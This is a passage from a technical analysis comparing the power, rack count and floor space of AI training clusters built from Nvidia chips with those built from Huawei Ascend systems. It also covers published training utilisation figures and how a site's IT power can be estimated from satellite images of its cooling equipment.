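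That is a seller's projection for a very large mixture-of-experts model, which favours the GB200's design. IFP argues that most training does not need such large groups of linked chips. It estimates that, with both using FP8, H200 clusters would cost about 50% more than Blackwell clusters with the same performance. Even at 2.5, the H200 would do better for FP8 training than CloudMatrix, at 4.6.

The H200's memory may give it a small advantage over the H100. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) measured training speed at different power limits. At 700 watts, the H200 processed 34,107 tokens (short pieces of text) per second and the H100 processed 30,271, a difference of 13%. If that carried over to a large cluster, the H200's power ratio would be about 1.4. The H100 was faster at power limits below the middle of the tested range, so an operator that capped its chips' power that low to save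 electricity would lose this benefit.

The number of chips a firm has is a tighter limit than their efficiency. With the roughly 10,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent each had in August 2026, the example run would take around 290 days and draw 13 megawatts. Sales have since stopped, so a firm that wants to finish sooner has to combine its H200s with other chips or rent capacity.

### Ordinary data halls and air cooling

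Standard A100 and Hopper servers use fans to blow cooling air through them. The reference rack needs liquid to cool its processors because it packs 72 of them into one cabinet. NVIDIA describes the rack's cooling as a hybrid, with air for the other components.

An operator can therefore put older chips in a conventional data hall without running liquid to the racks. But a full rack of four H100 servers draws 41 kilowatts, about four times what such halls commonly provide per rack. With a limit near 10 kilowatts per rack, each rack could hold only one server, and the example run would need about 3,660 racks. The rack ratio would rise from 5.7 to 23, while the power ratio would stay at 1.6.

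Floor space grows with the rack count. IFP sketched a 19-by-115-foot room for 2,700 H20s, with two rows of racks and aisles between and beside them. That is about 2.4 square metres per rack, excluding cooling equipment. At three square metres per rack, the figure used earlier for the Huawei cluster, the H100 cluster would take up about 2,700 square metres with full racks and 11,000 with one server per rack. The H20 cluster would need over 18,000 square metres even with full racks, or roughly two and a half football pitches.

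From outside, a hall full of H100s may look like any other data centre of the same power, because air-cooled servers don't need a distinctive building. An operator could also move into an existing site to avoid the attention that new construction might attract. The site would still need 37 megawatts for the computers, plus enough outdoor cooling equipment for that load.

Liquid cooling also doesn't always require a special site. Supermicro, a server maker, offers 180- and 240-kilowatt liquid-to-air units for GB200 racks in buildings that have no cooling tower or water supply. These units move the liquid's heat into the room's air, so the building needs enough air cooling for a 145-kilowatt rack.

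## How much larger is a cluster of Huawei Ascend chips?

For training in BF16, a cluster of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips needs about 2.3 times as much power as the reference system and nearly ten times as many racks. The newer Ascend 950DT adds hardware for FP8, and a cluster training in that format needs roughly 3.2 to 4.6 times as much power as the reference system. The range is wide because Huawei gives only a round figure for the power of each cabinet.

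### Why the chips lag

A chip's speed depends largely on how many transistors fit on its silicon. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, can fit far more than SMIC, on which Huawei increasingly relies. SMIC's best process in mass production is 7-nanometre class and fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. The TSMC process for Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, fits about 224 million. Blackwell uses an older TSMC process, so its density lead over SMIC's chips is smaller.

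US export controls are a large part of the reason. They keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light, out of China, so SMIC has to print its finest patterns in several passes on older machines. This slows production and raises costs. Chips made on older processes also tend to do less work per watt and per square millimetre, because their transistors are larger and take more energy to switch.

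The 910C has two dies (pieces of silicon) of about 665 square millimetres each. It performs 780 trillion BF16 operations per second, or 0.59 trillion per square millimetre. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has two dies of nearly 850 square millimetres each, about the largest a factory can print, and performs roughly 1.5 trillion per square millimetre.

The manufacturing process is only part of the explanation. Nvidia's A100 is also a 7-nanometre-class chip, and its power ratio is 3.2, so Huawei's newer design does about 1.4 times as much BF16 work per watt as the A100. Most 910Cs also contain dies made by TSMC rather than SMIC. Patel and colleagues report that every 910B and 910C sample obtained by the US government, the analysis firm TechInsights and others contained TSMC dies. Huawei had bought these through another company, Sophgo. A 910C with SMIC dies might exceed the published power figures.

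For the Ascend 950, Huawei shrank the two dies to about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason was yield, the share of dies that work. Defects are scattered across the silicon, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. At an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26% of 665-square-millimetre dies would have none, compared with 45% of the smaller dies. The smaller dies let Huawei make more chips, but each chip has less room for the circuits that do arithmetic.

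Huawei's 910C also has slower memory. It uses HBM2E, an older type of HBM, and reads 3.2 terabytes per second, compared with 8 for a Blackwell GPU. The full CloudMatrix system uses 1.8 times as much power per unit of memory bandwidth as the GB200 rack, according to Tom's Hardware. The ratio for arithmetic is 2.3, so an Ascend cluster compares better at generating text, which depends more on memory bandwidth, than at training.

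HBM is so scarce in China that Huawei made two versions of the 950. The 950PR has slower memory, at 1.6 terabytes per second, which Epoch AI thinks probably isn't HBM. Huawei intends the 950PR for processing prompts and for recommendation systems. The 950DT is the version for training, and its memory runs at 4 terabytes per second.

The older 910B appears to have one die, compared with two in the 910C. Patel and colleagues estimate that TSMC supplied 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, which matches one die per 910B and two per 910C. If the 910B's die runs as fast as each die in the 910C, a 910B reaches about 390 trillion BF16 operations per second, or 39% of an H100's speed.

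### Inside CloudMatrix 384

CloudMatrix 384 is Huawei's cloud version of a machine it sells as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. It is built from servers, each with eight 910Cs, four of Huawei's Kunpeng processors and seven switch chips. Four servers fill a rack. The system's four switch racks hold a second layer of switches, with enough capacity for every chip to send data at full speed at once. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports that less than 3% of bandwidth is lost between servers, so Huawei loses little speed by spreading the chips over so many racks.

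Optical cables make this possible. Copper can carry data at such rates only over short distances and can link two cabinets at most, according to *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025). Nvidia packs 72 GPUs into one rack partly so that copper can connect them. Huawei uses optical cables, so it does not have this reason to pack its chips tightly.

The system needs 6,912 optical modules, which convert electrical signals to light and back. Patel and colleagues give each module's speed as 400 gigabits per second, while Tom's Hardware gives 800. The lower figure fits the rest of the design better, because each chip can send 2,800 gigabits per second to the others, which would take exactly seven 400-gigabit modules. Seven more at the switch end make 14 per chip, the number in the subtitle of the SemiAnalysis article. The remaining four per chip are presumably for the separate network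 that joins one CloudMatrix to the next.

The optics probably use only about a tenth of the system's power. Huawei expects to save more than 550 kilowatts in a later machine by replacing 40,000 800-gigabit modules, or about 14 watts per module, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If a 400-gigabit module draws half as much, the 6,912 in CloudMatrix draw 48 of its 559 kilowatts. Without the modules, the power ratio would still be 2.1, so most of the extra power goes to the chips and the servers around them.

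Nvidia announced a similar machine, with 256 H100s linked by optics. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia never put it into production because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei accepted these drawbacks because its individual chips are weaker and power is easier to obtain in China.

### Why published efficiency gaps differ

Tom's Hardware gives a figure of 2.3, while the SemiAnalysis article gives 2.5 in its text and 2.6 in its subtitle. If CloudMatrix uses 1.86 watts for each trillion FLOP/s, different assumptions about the Nvidia rack produce all three figures.

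| Power of the GB200 rack | Watts per trillion FLOP/s | Efficiency gap |
|---|---|---|
| 145 kW (Tom's Hardware) | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 136 kW (implied by the SemiAnalysis text) | 0.76 | 2.5 |
| 129 kW (implied by the SemiAnalysis subtitle) | 0.72 | 2.6 |

The last two rows work backwards from the published ratios, so they show what would reconcile the figures but not what SemiAnalysis actually assumed.

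The switch racks explain only part of the rack ratio of 9.6, which would still be 7.2 without them. Even if the other 12 racks drew all the power, they would average only 47 kilowatts each, a third of what the reference rack draws.

Huawei had sold more than 300 of these machines by September 2025, according to Xu, and TechNode reported more than 1,000 a year later. A thousand full systems would hold 384,000 chips, match the rated BF16 speed of about 303,000 H100s, and draw 559 megawatts. GB200 racks with the same rated speed would draw about 240 megawatts.

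Electricity is cheap enough that a user who isn't hiding the cluster can tolerate the extra consumption. Tom's Hardware reports a price of $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions. At that price, the extra 74 gigawatt-hours that CloudMatrix would use for the example run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $4 million, excluding cooling.

### Is the 950DT faster than the 910C?

How much larger a cluster of Ascend chips is depends on the number format. Huawei first announced the 950DT with 144 gigabytes of memory and a speed of about 1,000 trillion FP8 operations per second. The cabinet Huawei now lists uses a slower version with 96 gigabytes. Dividing the cabinet's speed by its 64 chips gives 486 trillion operations per second per chip in BF16 and 919 trillion in FP8.

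| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT (cabinet version) | Ascend 950DT (fastest version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (trillion/s) | 780 | 486 | 547 |
| FP8 (trillion/s) | none | 919 | 1,034 |
| INT8 (trillion/s) | about 1,560 (estimate) | 919 | about 1,034 (estimate) |
| H100-equivalents, BF16 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| H100-equivalents, FP8 run | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Memory (GB) | 128 | 96 | 144 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

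The INT8 estimates assume that the 910C runs INT8 at twice its BF16 speed and that the 950DT runs it at its FP8 speed. On that basis, the 950DT is about 40% slower than the 910C in INT8, which matters for running models but little for training them.

In BF16 the cabinet's 950DT is 38% slower than the 910C. In an FP8 run it is 18% faster, because the 910C has to use BF16 instead. Any steps that stay in BF16 reduce this advantage. If a share f of the operations uses FP8, the two chips take equally long when

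f ÷ 919 + (1 − f) ÷ 486 = 1 ÷ 780

which gives f = 0.8. The cabinet's 950DT is therefore faster only if more than 80% of the arithmetic runs in FP8. For the fastest version, the share is 63%. Huawei has also developed its own 8-bit format, HiF8, which Xu describes as nearly as precise as 16-bit numbers. If that holds up in practice, developers could move more of a training run into 8 bits.

Huawei projects a smaller gain in training speed than the chips' FP8 ratings imply. Xu expected a full Atlas 950 SuperPoD to train 17 times as fast as the 910C machine. It has 21 times as many chips, so each new chip would train about 20% slower than an old one. Based on the chips' ratings, the machine's gain would be 15-fold with BF16 and 28-fold with FP8. Huawei may have assumed limited use of FP8, or losses in the much larger network.

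Xu gives the 950DT's total bandwidth to other chips as 2 terabytes per second, 2.5 times that of the 910C. This could help the 950DT reach higher utilisation, which the table doesn't include.

### The Atlas 950 SuperPoD

The full SuperPoD that Xu announced has 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips. Its 160 cabinets, 128 for chips and 32 for communications equipment, take up 1,000 square metres. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025) compares this area to two basketball courts and points out that a real site would need more space for chillers and power equipment.

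Huawei advertises 8 EFLOP/s in FP8 for the SuperPoD (one EFLOP/s is 1,000 PFLOP/s). With the cabinets it now lists, at 58.8 PFLOP/s each, the SuperPoD would reach 7.5 EFLOP/s. About 21 reference racks have the same rated speed in FP8, so the SuperPoD needs 7.7 times as many racks, or 6.1 times as many counting only the cabinets with chips. At three square metres per rack, the reference racks would fit in about 63 square metres, and the SuperPoD takes up about 16 times as much floor space. Huawei's layout allows more than six square metres per cabinet, and a tighter layout would reduce the difference.

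Huawei has not given the SuperPoD's total power. At about 100 kilowatts each, the 128 compute cabinets would draw 12.8 megawatts. If each communications cabinet draws a third as much as a compute cabinet, the whole system would draw 13.9 megawatts, compared with 3.0 megawatts for the reference racks.

The cabinets may normally draw less than that, judging by their chips' likely power use. Huawei's plug-in card with a slower 950 chip draws less than 600 watts. The cabinet's faster chips might draw 700 watts each, including memory. Multiplying by 1.53 to cover the rest of the server, as Epoch AI does for Nvidia systems, gives about 69 kilowatts per cabinet. The SuperPoD would then need 9.6 megawatts.

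The next table uses both estimates and includes the communications cabinets. For FP8 runs, it assumes that CloudMatrix uses BF16 and that the other systems do all their arithmetic in FP8.

| System | Power ratio, BF16 | Power ratio, FP8 | Rack ratio, BF16 | Rack ratio, FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 9.6 | 19 |
| Atlas 950, 69 kW per compute cabinet | 3.0 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 7.7 |
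| Atlas 950, 100 kW per compute cabinet | 4.3 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 7.7 |

For the same amount of computing in BF16, the SuperPoD needs more power than CloudMatrix on either estimate. To match CloudMatrix, each of its compute cabinets would have to draw about 53 kilowatts. In FP8 it needs up to 30% less power than CloudMatrix, or about the same if the cabinets draw 100 kilowatts. Huawei's projection of a 17-fold gain in training speed suggests no power saving, because seventeen CloudMatrix systems would draw 9.5 megawatts, no more than the lower estimate for one SuperPoD.

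The improvement in racks is clearer. A compute cabinet holds 64 chips instead of 32, and for an FP8 run the rack ratio falls from 19 to under 8. The denser cabinets need liquid cooling as well as air. Each weighs 1.7 tonnes, or about two tonnes per square metre, which could be too heavy for some existing buildings. For ordinary data halls, Huawei offers the air-cooled Atlas 850E, which fits standard racks and connects up to 96 accelerators, according to *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026).

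Huawei also plans to join 64 SuperPoDs into a "SuperCluster" of 524,288 chips. If built with the current cabinet version, it would match the BF16 computing power of about 258,000 H100s and draw about 610 to 890 megawatts. Colossus 2 has more than four times as much computing power, with 946 megawatts of power.

### What has shipped

Xu promised the full SuperPoD for the fourth quarter of 2026. Huawei first showed a real machine in public in July, at an AI conference in Shanghai. It had 1,024 chips in 16 compute cabinets. Huawei's product page now lists versions with 64 or 1,024 chips and gives 1,024 as the maximum.

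TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reports that Huawei's cloud business set September 30 to start renting out 1,024-chip clusters in China, and November 30 for other countries. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) describes two working sites. Huawei and China Telecom opened a liquid-cooled cluster in Shanghai in September, with room for up to 1,024 chips. The second site, in Shantou, opened in November to run models for customers abroad and cost 1 billion yuan (about $150 million).

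The 950DT system is in use, but the largest version with a confirmed size is an eighth of the size Huawei announced. One of these smaller systems would draw around 1.2 to 1.7 megawatts and match fewer than three reference racks in FP8.

The 1,024-chip version corresponds to one pod in Huawei's network design. According to Epoch AI, the design joins 64 chips in a cabinet, 16 cabinets in a pod, and eight pods in the full system. Unlike CloudMatrix, this design cannot let thousands of chips all communicate at full speed, so data sent between distant chips may hit congestion. A developer can still connect many smaller machines over a conventional network, as Nvidia's customers do with their racks. The delay to the full version therefore has little effect on the power a large cluster needs, unless the conventional network lowers utilisation.

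### DeepSeek's planned cluster

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The site, in Ulanqab, could start partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan.

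With the cabinet version of the chip, the cluster would equal about 79,000 H100s in BF16 or 74,000 in FP8. With the fastest version, it would equal 84,000 to 88,000. These figures are close to Epoch AI's estimate of 81,000 for Huawei's existing Horinger site in the same region.

The chips would fill 2,500 compute cabinets, plus 625 communications cabinets if the proportion is the same as in the full SuperPoD. The whole cluster would draw about 190 to 270 megawatts, depending on which of the two estimates of cabinet power is used, or 225 to 380 with cooling and other overheads. Reference racks with the same FP8 speed would draw 59 megawatts before overheads.

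These figures fit the reported size of the site. Bloomberg's sources describe a project of around one gigawatt, and the 160,000 chips would provide only part of its computing. On this estimate, the chips would use between a quarter and two-fifths of the site's power.

DeepSeek intends to use the chips to run its models and has no current plans to train on them, although Huawei designed the 950DT partly for training. The chips suit this use because a cabinet of them has 256 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, so even at 100 kilowatts it needs only about 1.6 times as much power per unit of bandwidth as the reference rack. If used for training, the cluster could complete the example run in about 20 days, using FP8 at 40% utilisation.

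Chip supply may delay the cluster. Shortages of advanced memory and other parts limit this year's output of the 950DT to a few hundred thousand chips, and Huawei could take more than a year to fill the order, according to 快科技's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026).

### Other Chinese chips

Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and Biren all design their own accelerators, but their power ratios are hard to calculate without comparable power figures for complete systems. The server maker Sugon has shown a machine with 100,000 domestic accelerators, the Dawning 8000, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). The number of accelerators alone doesn't determine computing power, since at BF16 100,000 910Cs would equal 79,000 H100s, and 100,000 910Bs would equal about half as many. Any designer that relies on SMIC faces the same limit on transistor density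 as Huawei, so a much lower power ratio would have to come from a better design.

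## How much of their rated speed do domestic chips deliver in training?

Huawei's Ascend chips have trained conventional large models at 43–52% of their rated speed after tuning. They have trained mixture-of-experts models, the type DeepSeek builds, at 17–34%. The power ratios calculated so far mostly assume that Ascend and Nvidia clusters reach the same percentage of their rated speed. Allowing for the difference multiplies the ratios by between 1 and 2, with 1.5 as a reasonable middle value.

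### How a cluster of many weak chips loses speed

A model that is too large for one chip has to be split. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group, as on an assembly line. The later groups sit idle until the first data arrive, and the earlier ones sit idle at the end. With p groups and n portions of data per update of the model,

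idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n)

*Pangu Ultra* (2025), Huawei's report on a model with 135 billion parameters, describes training on 8,192 Ascend chips. They held 128 copies of the model, each split across eight groups of chips. For most of the training, each update used 2,048 pieces of text, or 16 per copy, which would have left the chips idle 30% of the time. Huawei reduced this to 6.8% by giving each group six small sets of layers instead of one large set, which has the same effect on the idle share as using six times as many pieces of text per copy.

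Adding chips increases the idle share again. With four times as many copies of the model and the same amount of text per update, each copy would get only four pieces, and the idle share would rise to 23%. Developers can use more text per update, but beyond some point this makes training less effective. A restricted developer needs more chips for the same computing power, so it reaches that point at a lower level of total computing power.

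The chips also spend time exchanging data. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910Cs. Before the engineers tuned the system, communication took up 52% of the chips' working time. One cause was that each of the 910C's two dies has only 64 gigabytes of memory, so the engineers initially had to split each layer among four dies.

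Mixture-of-experts models add another kind of traffic, because their specialised parts may sit on different chips. *UBEP* (2026) identifies a bottleneck in how CloudMatrix handles this traffic. The standard method divides the exchange into phases, and every chip must wait for the slowest one to finish a phase before starting the next.

Failures become more frequent as the number of parts grows, because one broken chip or cable can stop the whole run. The example run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 37,000 910Cs or 11,600 Blackwell GPUs. Suppose each accelerator, with its cables and its share of the switches, stops the run once in ten years, and each stop loses 20 minutes of training time. The Huawei cluster would stop ten times a day and lose 14% of its time, while the Nvidia cluster would stop three times a day and lose 4%. Assuming equal reliability per chip favors Huawei, since its cluster would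 also contain about 670,000 optical modules.

### CANN and CUDA

Developers program Nvidia's chips through its CUDA software. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, consists of a runtime, a library of ready-made operations, a compiler and a communication library, according to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026). An add-on connects CANN to PyTorch, the framework in which most researchers write their models. Huawei first released CANN in 2018, and Epoch AI considers it years behind CUDA. Nvidia improved CUDA partly by fixing problems that leading AI companies found while pushing its chips to their limits, and Huawei has had fewer such customers.

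Immature software slows training most when a model uses a new technique. *SLAI T-Rex* reports that ordinary matrix multiplication kept the Ascend's matrix units over 90% busy. But DeepSeek-V4 also uses sparse attention, which processes only selected parts of the preceding text. These operations took up about a quarter of the computing time, and the chips spent most of that time moving data and looking up addresses. Each training step also launched over 200,000 separate operations, many of which did little except copy numbers or convert them to another format.

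A power-saving feature can slow training. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), which tested training on 4,096 Ascend devices, found that the model's many very short operations sometimes triggered the chips' idle mode in the middle of a run, lowering their clock speed.

The FP8 power ratio for CloudMatrix already accounts for the 910C's lack of FP8 hardware. To avoid counting that lack twice, the utilisation figures for the 910C and older Ascends have to be read as shares of their BF16 speed.

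### Published training runs

Pangu Ultra is a dense model, so it uses all its parameters for every token. With the improved pipeline, its utilisation was about 43%. Huawei then combined operations so the chips could calculate and communicate at the same time, and utilisation rose to over 52%.

Mixture-of-experts models achieve lower utilisation. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 18.9% for a model with 718 billion parameters on about 4,000 Ascend chips, and 30.0% on about 6,000 after tuning. The engineers kept more traffic inside each server and moved the model's specialised parts between chips to even out the load. Tokens processed per chip rose by 60%, which matches the gain in utilisation. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports a further 35% relative gain in utilisation for a smaller model that needed less communication.

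Those clusters used older servers. The 910C machines have much faster links between servers, which should help. *SLAI T-Rex* reached 34.2% of rated speed on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, up from 11.7% with an openly available recipe. This was post-training, which adjusts a finished model, but it updated every parameter, so it used the same kind of arithmetic as the initial training.

*HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested new training software on the same type of machine. On 64 chips, a dense model with about 7 billion parameters reached 48% utilisation, up from 36% with Megatron, a widely used training framework. A mixture-of-experts model with 505 billion parameters reached only 19% on 384 chips.

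| Model | Type | Hardware | Before tuning | Best result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | dense | 8,192 older Ascends | 43% | 52% | *Pangu Ultra* |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | mixture-of-experts | about 6,000 older Ascends | 18.9% | 30.0% | *Pangu Ultra MoE* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | mixture-of-experts | 910Cs | 11.7% | 34.2% | *SLAI T-Rex* |
| 7-billion-parameter model | dense | 64 910Cs | 35.7% | 48.0% | Sun and colleagues |
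| 505-billion-parameter model | mixture-of-experts | 384 910Cs | – | 19.1% | Sun and colleagues |

The percentages in the last two rows are slightly too high to use in the power ratio, because Sun and colleagues divide by a rated speed of about 353 trillion operations per second per die, whereas Huawei's figure for CloudMatrix works out to 390. Using Huawei's figure lowers 48% to 43% and 19% to 17%.

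The 505-billion-parameter result also shows that communication is only part of the problem. The chips spent 65% of each step computing, so without any waiting, utilisation would still have been 29%. To save memory, they discarded intermediate results in 47 of the 51 layers and recalculated them later. This adds about 30% to the arithmetic, but utilisation doesn't count the repeated work.

Huawei or its partners produced all the results in the table, and none of those results covers a whole training run, including failures. The 19% figure comes from 21 training steps, which took less than three minutes. A full run would average a lower share of rated speed than these short tests suggest, though the same is true of Nvidia clusters.

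### DeepSeek's failed R2 run

DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips is the best-known failure. Chinese regulators had encouraged the company to switch from Nvidia to Huawei after it released R1 in January 2025, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. The team could not complete a successful training run, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. SiliconANGLE (2025) mentions complaints at the time about unstable chips, slow links between them and inferior software.

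The accounts rest on unnamed sources and give no utilisation figure. If they are accurate, the problem was reliability more than speed, and adding chips would not have solved it. DeepSeek has since used Ascends for part of V4's training, according to a Reuters report cited in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026). Neither Huawei nor DeepSeek has said which part, which matters because fine-tuning a model is much less demanding than training it from scratch.

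### Meituan's 50,000-chip run

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, offers the strongest evidence that a very large training run on domestic chips can succeed. In June 2026 it released LongCat-2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters. According to The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*, the company calls it the first trillion-parameter model trained and run entirely on a 50,000-chip domestic cluster. Meituan reports in *LongCat-2.0* that training used over 35 trillion tokens and never had to return to an earlier saved version because of an error.

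Meituan hasn't named the chip's maker. Its technical post, quoted in eesel AI's *LongCat 2.0*, says only that each accelerator has much less memory than the H800's 80 gigabytes. Cunningham concludes that the chips were probably Ascend 910Bs, which have 64 gigabytes, because the 910C has 128. However, XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* reports that many observers suspect the 910C. The memory figure is consistent with either chip, because training software treats the 910C's two dies as separate devices with 64 gigabytes each. If Meituan used 910Cs and counted each die as an accelerator, its 50,000 accelerators would be 25,000 chips.

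In both cases, each device would have a rated speed of about 390 trillion operations per second, which makes a rough estimate of utilisation possible. LongCat-2.0 uses an average of 48 billion parameters per token, and training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

Meituan says training took "millions of accelerator-days". If it took two million, each device averaged 58 trillion operations per second, or 15% of its rated speed, including downtime. If it took three million, the average falls to 10%. These estimates leave out the computation for attention, so the true figures are somewhat higher. Even so, Meituan appears to have completed the run by using a great many chips rather than by using each one efficiently.

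Meituan's engineers also report that tuning raised throughput by over 35% compared with a basic setup. Other accounts mention 1.5 times higher utilisation and 70% fewer daily failures, but Cunningham credits these gains to Huawei and XYZ Labs credits them to Meituan. Without the starting values, these gains are little help in comparing the cluster with one built from Nvidia chips.

### Running models is easier than training them

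Claims that Huawei's Ascend chips can replace Nvidia's often concern running finished models. In July 2026, a purported transcript of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors circulated online. The Lowdown's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* published parts of it. Liang reportedly said that Huawei's systems could replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks, using four Huawei chips for each Nvidia chip, according to Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*.

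On rated speed, one Blackwell GPU equals 3.2 Ascend 910Cs in BF16, or about five Ascend 950DTs in FP8. Liang's ratio falls between these two figures, so if it held for training, Ascend chips would lose little or nothing to lower utilisation. Cunningham thinks it holds only for running models. He estimates that a GB300 is about three times as fast as a 950DT at running models, but eight to ten times as fast in training.

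Huawei's smaller gap in memory bandwidth helps when running a model, which also needs less coordination across the cluster than training does. Cunningham estimates that the 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as the GB300, while the 910C uses around three times as much. The 910C delivered roughly 60% of an H100's performance in earlier DeepSeek tests of running models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips*.

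For the text-generating part of reinforcement learning, a 950DT cluster would need much less extra power than the ratios for ordinary training suggest.

### Is tuning closing the gap?

One reason to expect the gap to close is that software has produced large gains on unchanged hardware. Tuning nearly tripled utilisation on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Sun and colleagues' software made training a third faster than it was with Megatron. *SLAI T-Rex* also used an AI agent to rewrite slow operations for the Ascend, which could reduce the need for scarce specialists. Epoch AI expects a feedback loop if more Chinese developers train on Ascends, since they would expose weaknesses that Huawei could fix. By February 2026, developers had pre-trained 43 mainstream models on the chips, according to CnTechPost's *Huawei's 2025 revenue exceeds $127.6 billion* (2026).

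However, the best results have improved slowly. Among the large mixture-of-experts models in the table, the highest figure rose from 30% in May 2025 to 34% in July 2026, even though the newer hardware had much better links. The starting figure, before tuning, was 18.9% for Pangu Ultra MoE and only 11.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro a year later. Much of the tuning was specific to one model's design, so engineers had to start again when DeepSeek introduced a new form of attention. Cunningham writes that DeepSeek and Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, still appear to keep their Nvidia chips for the most important training runs.

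Developers can therefore expect good utilisation for a familiar design after months of work, but a new design may start at a third of that level. This favours developers willing to fit their models to the Ascend, as Huawei did when it simulated about 10,000 configurations to choose the dimensions of Pangu Ultra MoE.

### A correction for the power ratio

The correction is the reference system's utilisation divided by the Ascend cluster's. Published figures for Nvidia clusters are hard to compare directly because developers count useful arithmetic in different ways. *ForgeTrain* (2026), which counts arithmetic the same way for H100s and Ascends, finds that attention makes up 19% of the arithmetic in one small model and 27% in another. A formula that leaves attention out would therefore understate utilisation by a different amount for each model.

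DeepSeek-V3 is the closest match for the mixture-of-experts results. By the estimate given earlier, it averaged at least 33% of its H800s' BF16 speed over 60 days. The figure counts downtime, which lowers it, but FP8 training raises it. Cunningham's comparison of a GB300 with a 950DT provides a second check. The GB300 has about five times the rated speed and, in his model, eight to ten times the training speed, which implies a correction of 1.6 to 2. His model partly relies on Huawei's 30% figure for Pangu Ultra MoE, so it isn't independent of the results in the table.

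A low correction of 1.0 suits a well-tuned dense model, for which the Ascend's 43% is no worse than the 40% assumed for the reference system. The middle value of 1.5 is based on a tuned mixture-of-experts model. Its 30% falls to 27% after a one-tenth reduction for more frequent failures, compared with the reference system's 40%. The high value of 2.0 is roughly the ratio of DeepSeek-V3's 33% to the 505-billion-parameter model's 17%.

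The next table applies these corrections. In each row of power ratios, both clusters use the same number format. The last two rows show the example run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

| | Low (1.0) | Middle (1.5) | High (2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384, power ratio in BF16 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Atlas 950 at 69 kW per cabinet, power ratio in FP8 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Atlas 950 at 100 kW per cabinet, power ratio in FP8 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
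| CloudMatrix IT power for the example run (MW) | 54 | 81 | 108 |
| CloudMatrix racks for the example run | 1,552 | 2,320 | 3,088 |

The Atlas 950 rows are less certain because their correction is based on older chips. The 950DT's faster links may help, but developers have little experience training in FP8 on Ascends.

If only the reference cluster uses FP8, the middle ratio for CloudMatrix would rise from 3.5 to 5.2, assuming FP8 speeds up training by a factor of 1.5 in practice rather than the rated factor of two.

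The true correction could also be above 2.0. *SLAI T-Rex* measured 11.7% before tuning, which would make the correction 3.4. A developer without skilled engineers, or without time for tuning, could therefore need almost eight times the reference cluster's power in BF16.

Like the earlier ratios, these figures describe the capacity an operator has to install, and the average load would rise by less.

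## What does a working Ascend site look like from outside?

From above, Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia looks much like other large data centres, with cooling towers and chillers on the roofs and backup generators beside the buildings. Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment on satellite images, estimated the IT power of the three working buildings at 170 megawatts, and inferred from this that they hold about 113,000 Ascend chips. The images support the power estimate fairly well, but the chip count also depends on an assumed power use per chip, so Horinger is a weak test of the power ratio.

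### From cooling units to megawatts

Because a site's cooling has to match its IT power, the equipment on the roofs gives a way to estimate the load. Epoch AI based its cooling model on the specifications of hundreds of products. An analyst identifies the type of equipment, counts the units and measures features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of each unit. Counting fans takes images with about 30 centimetres per pixel or better, which commercial satellite companies sell. The final step is

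IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting.

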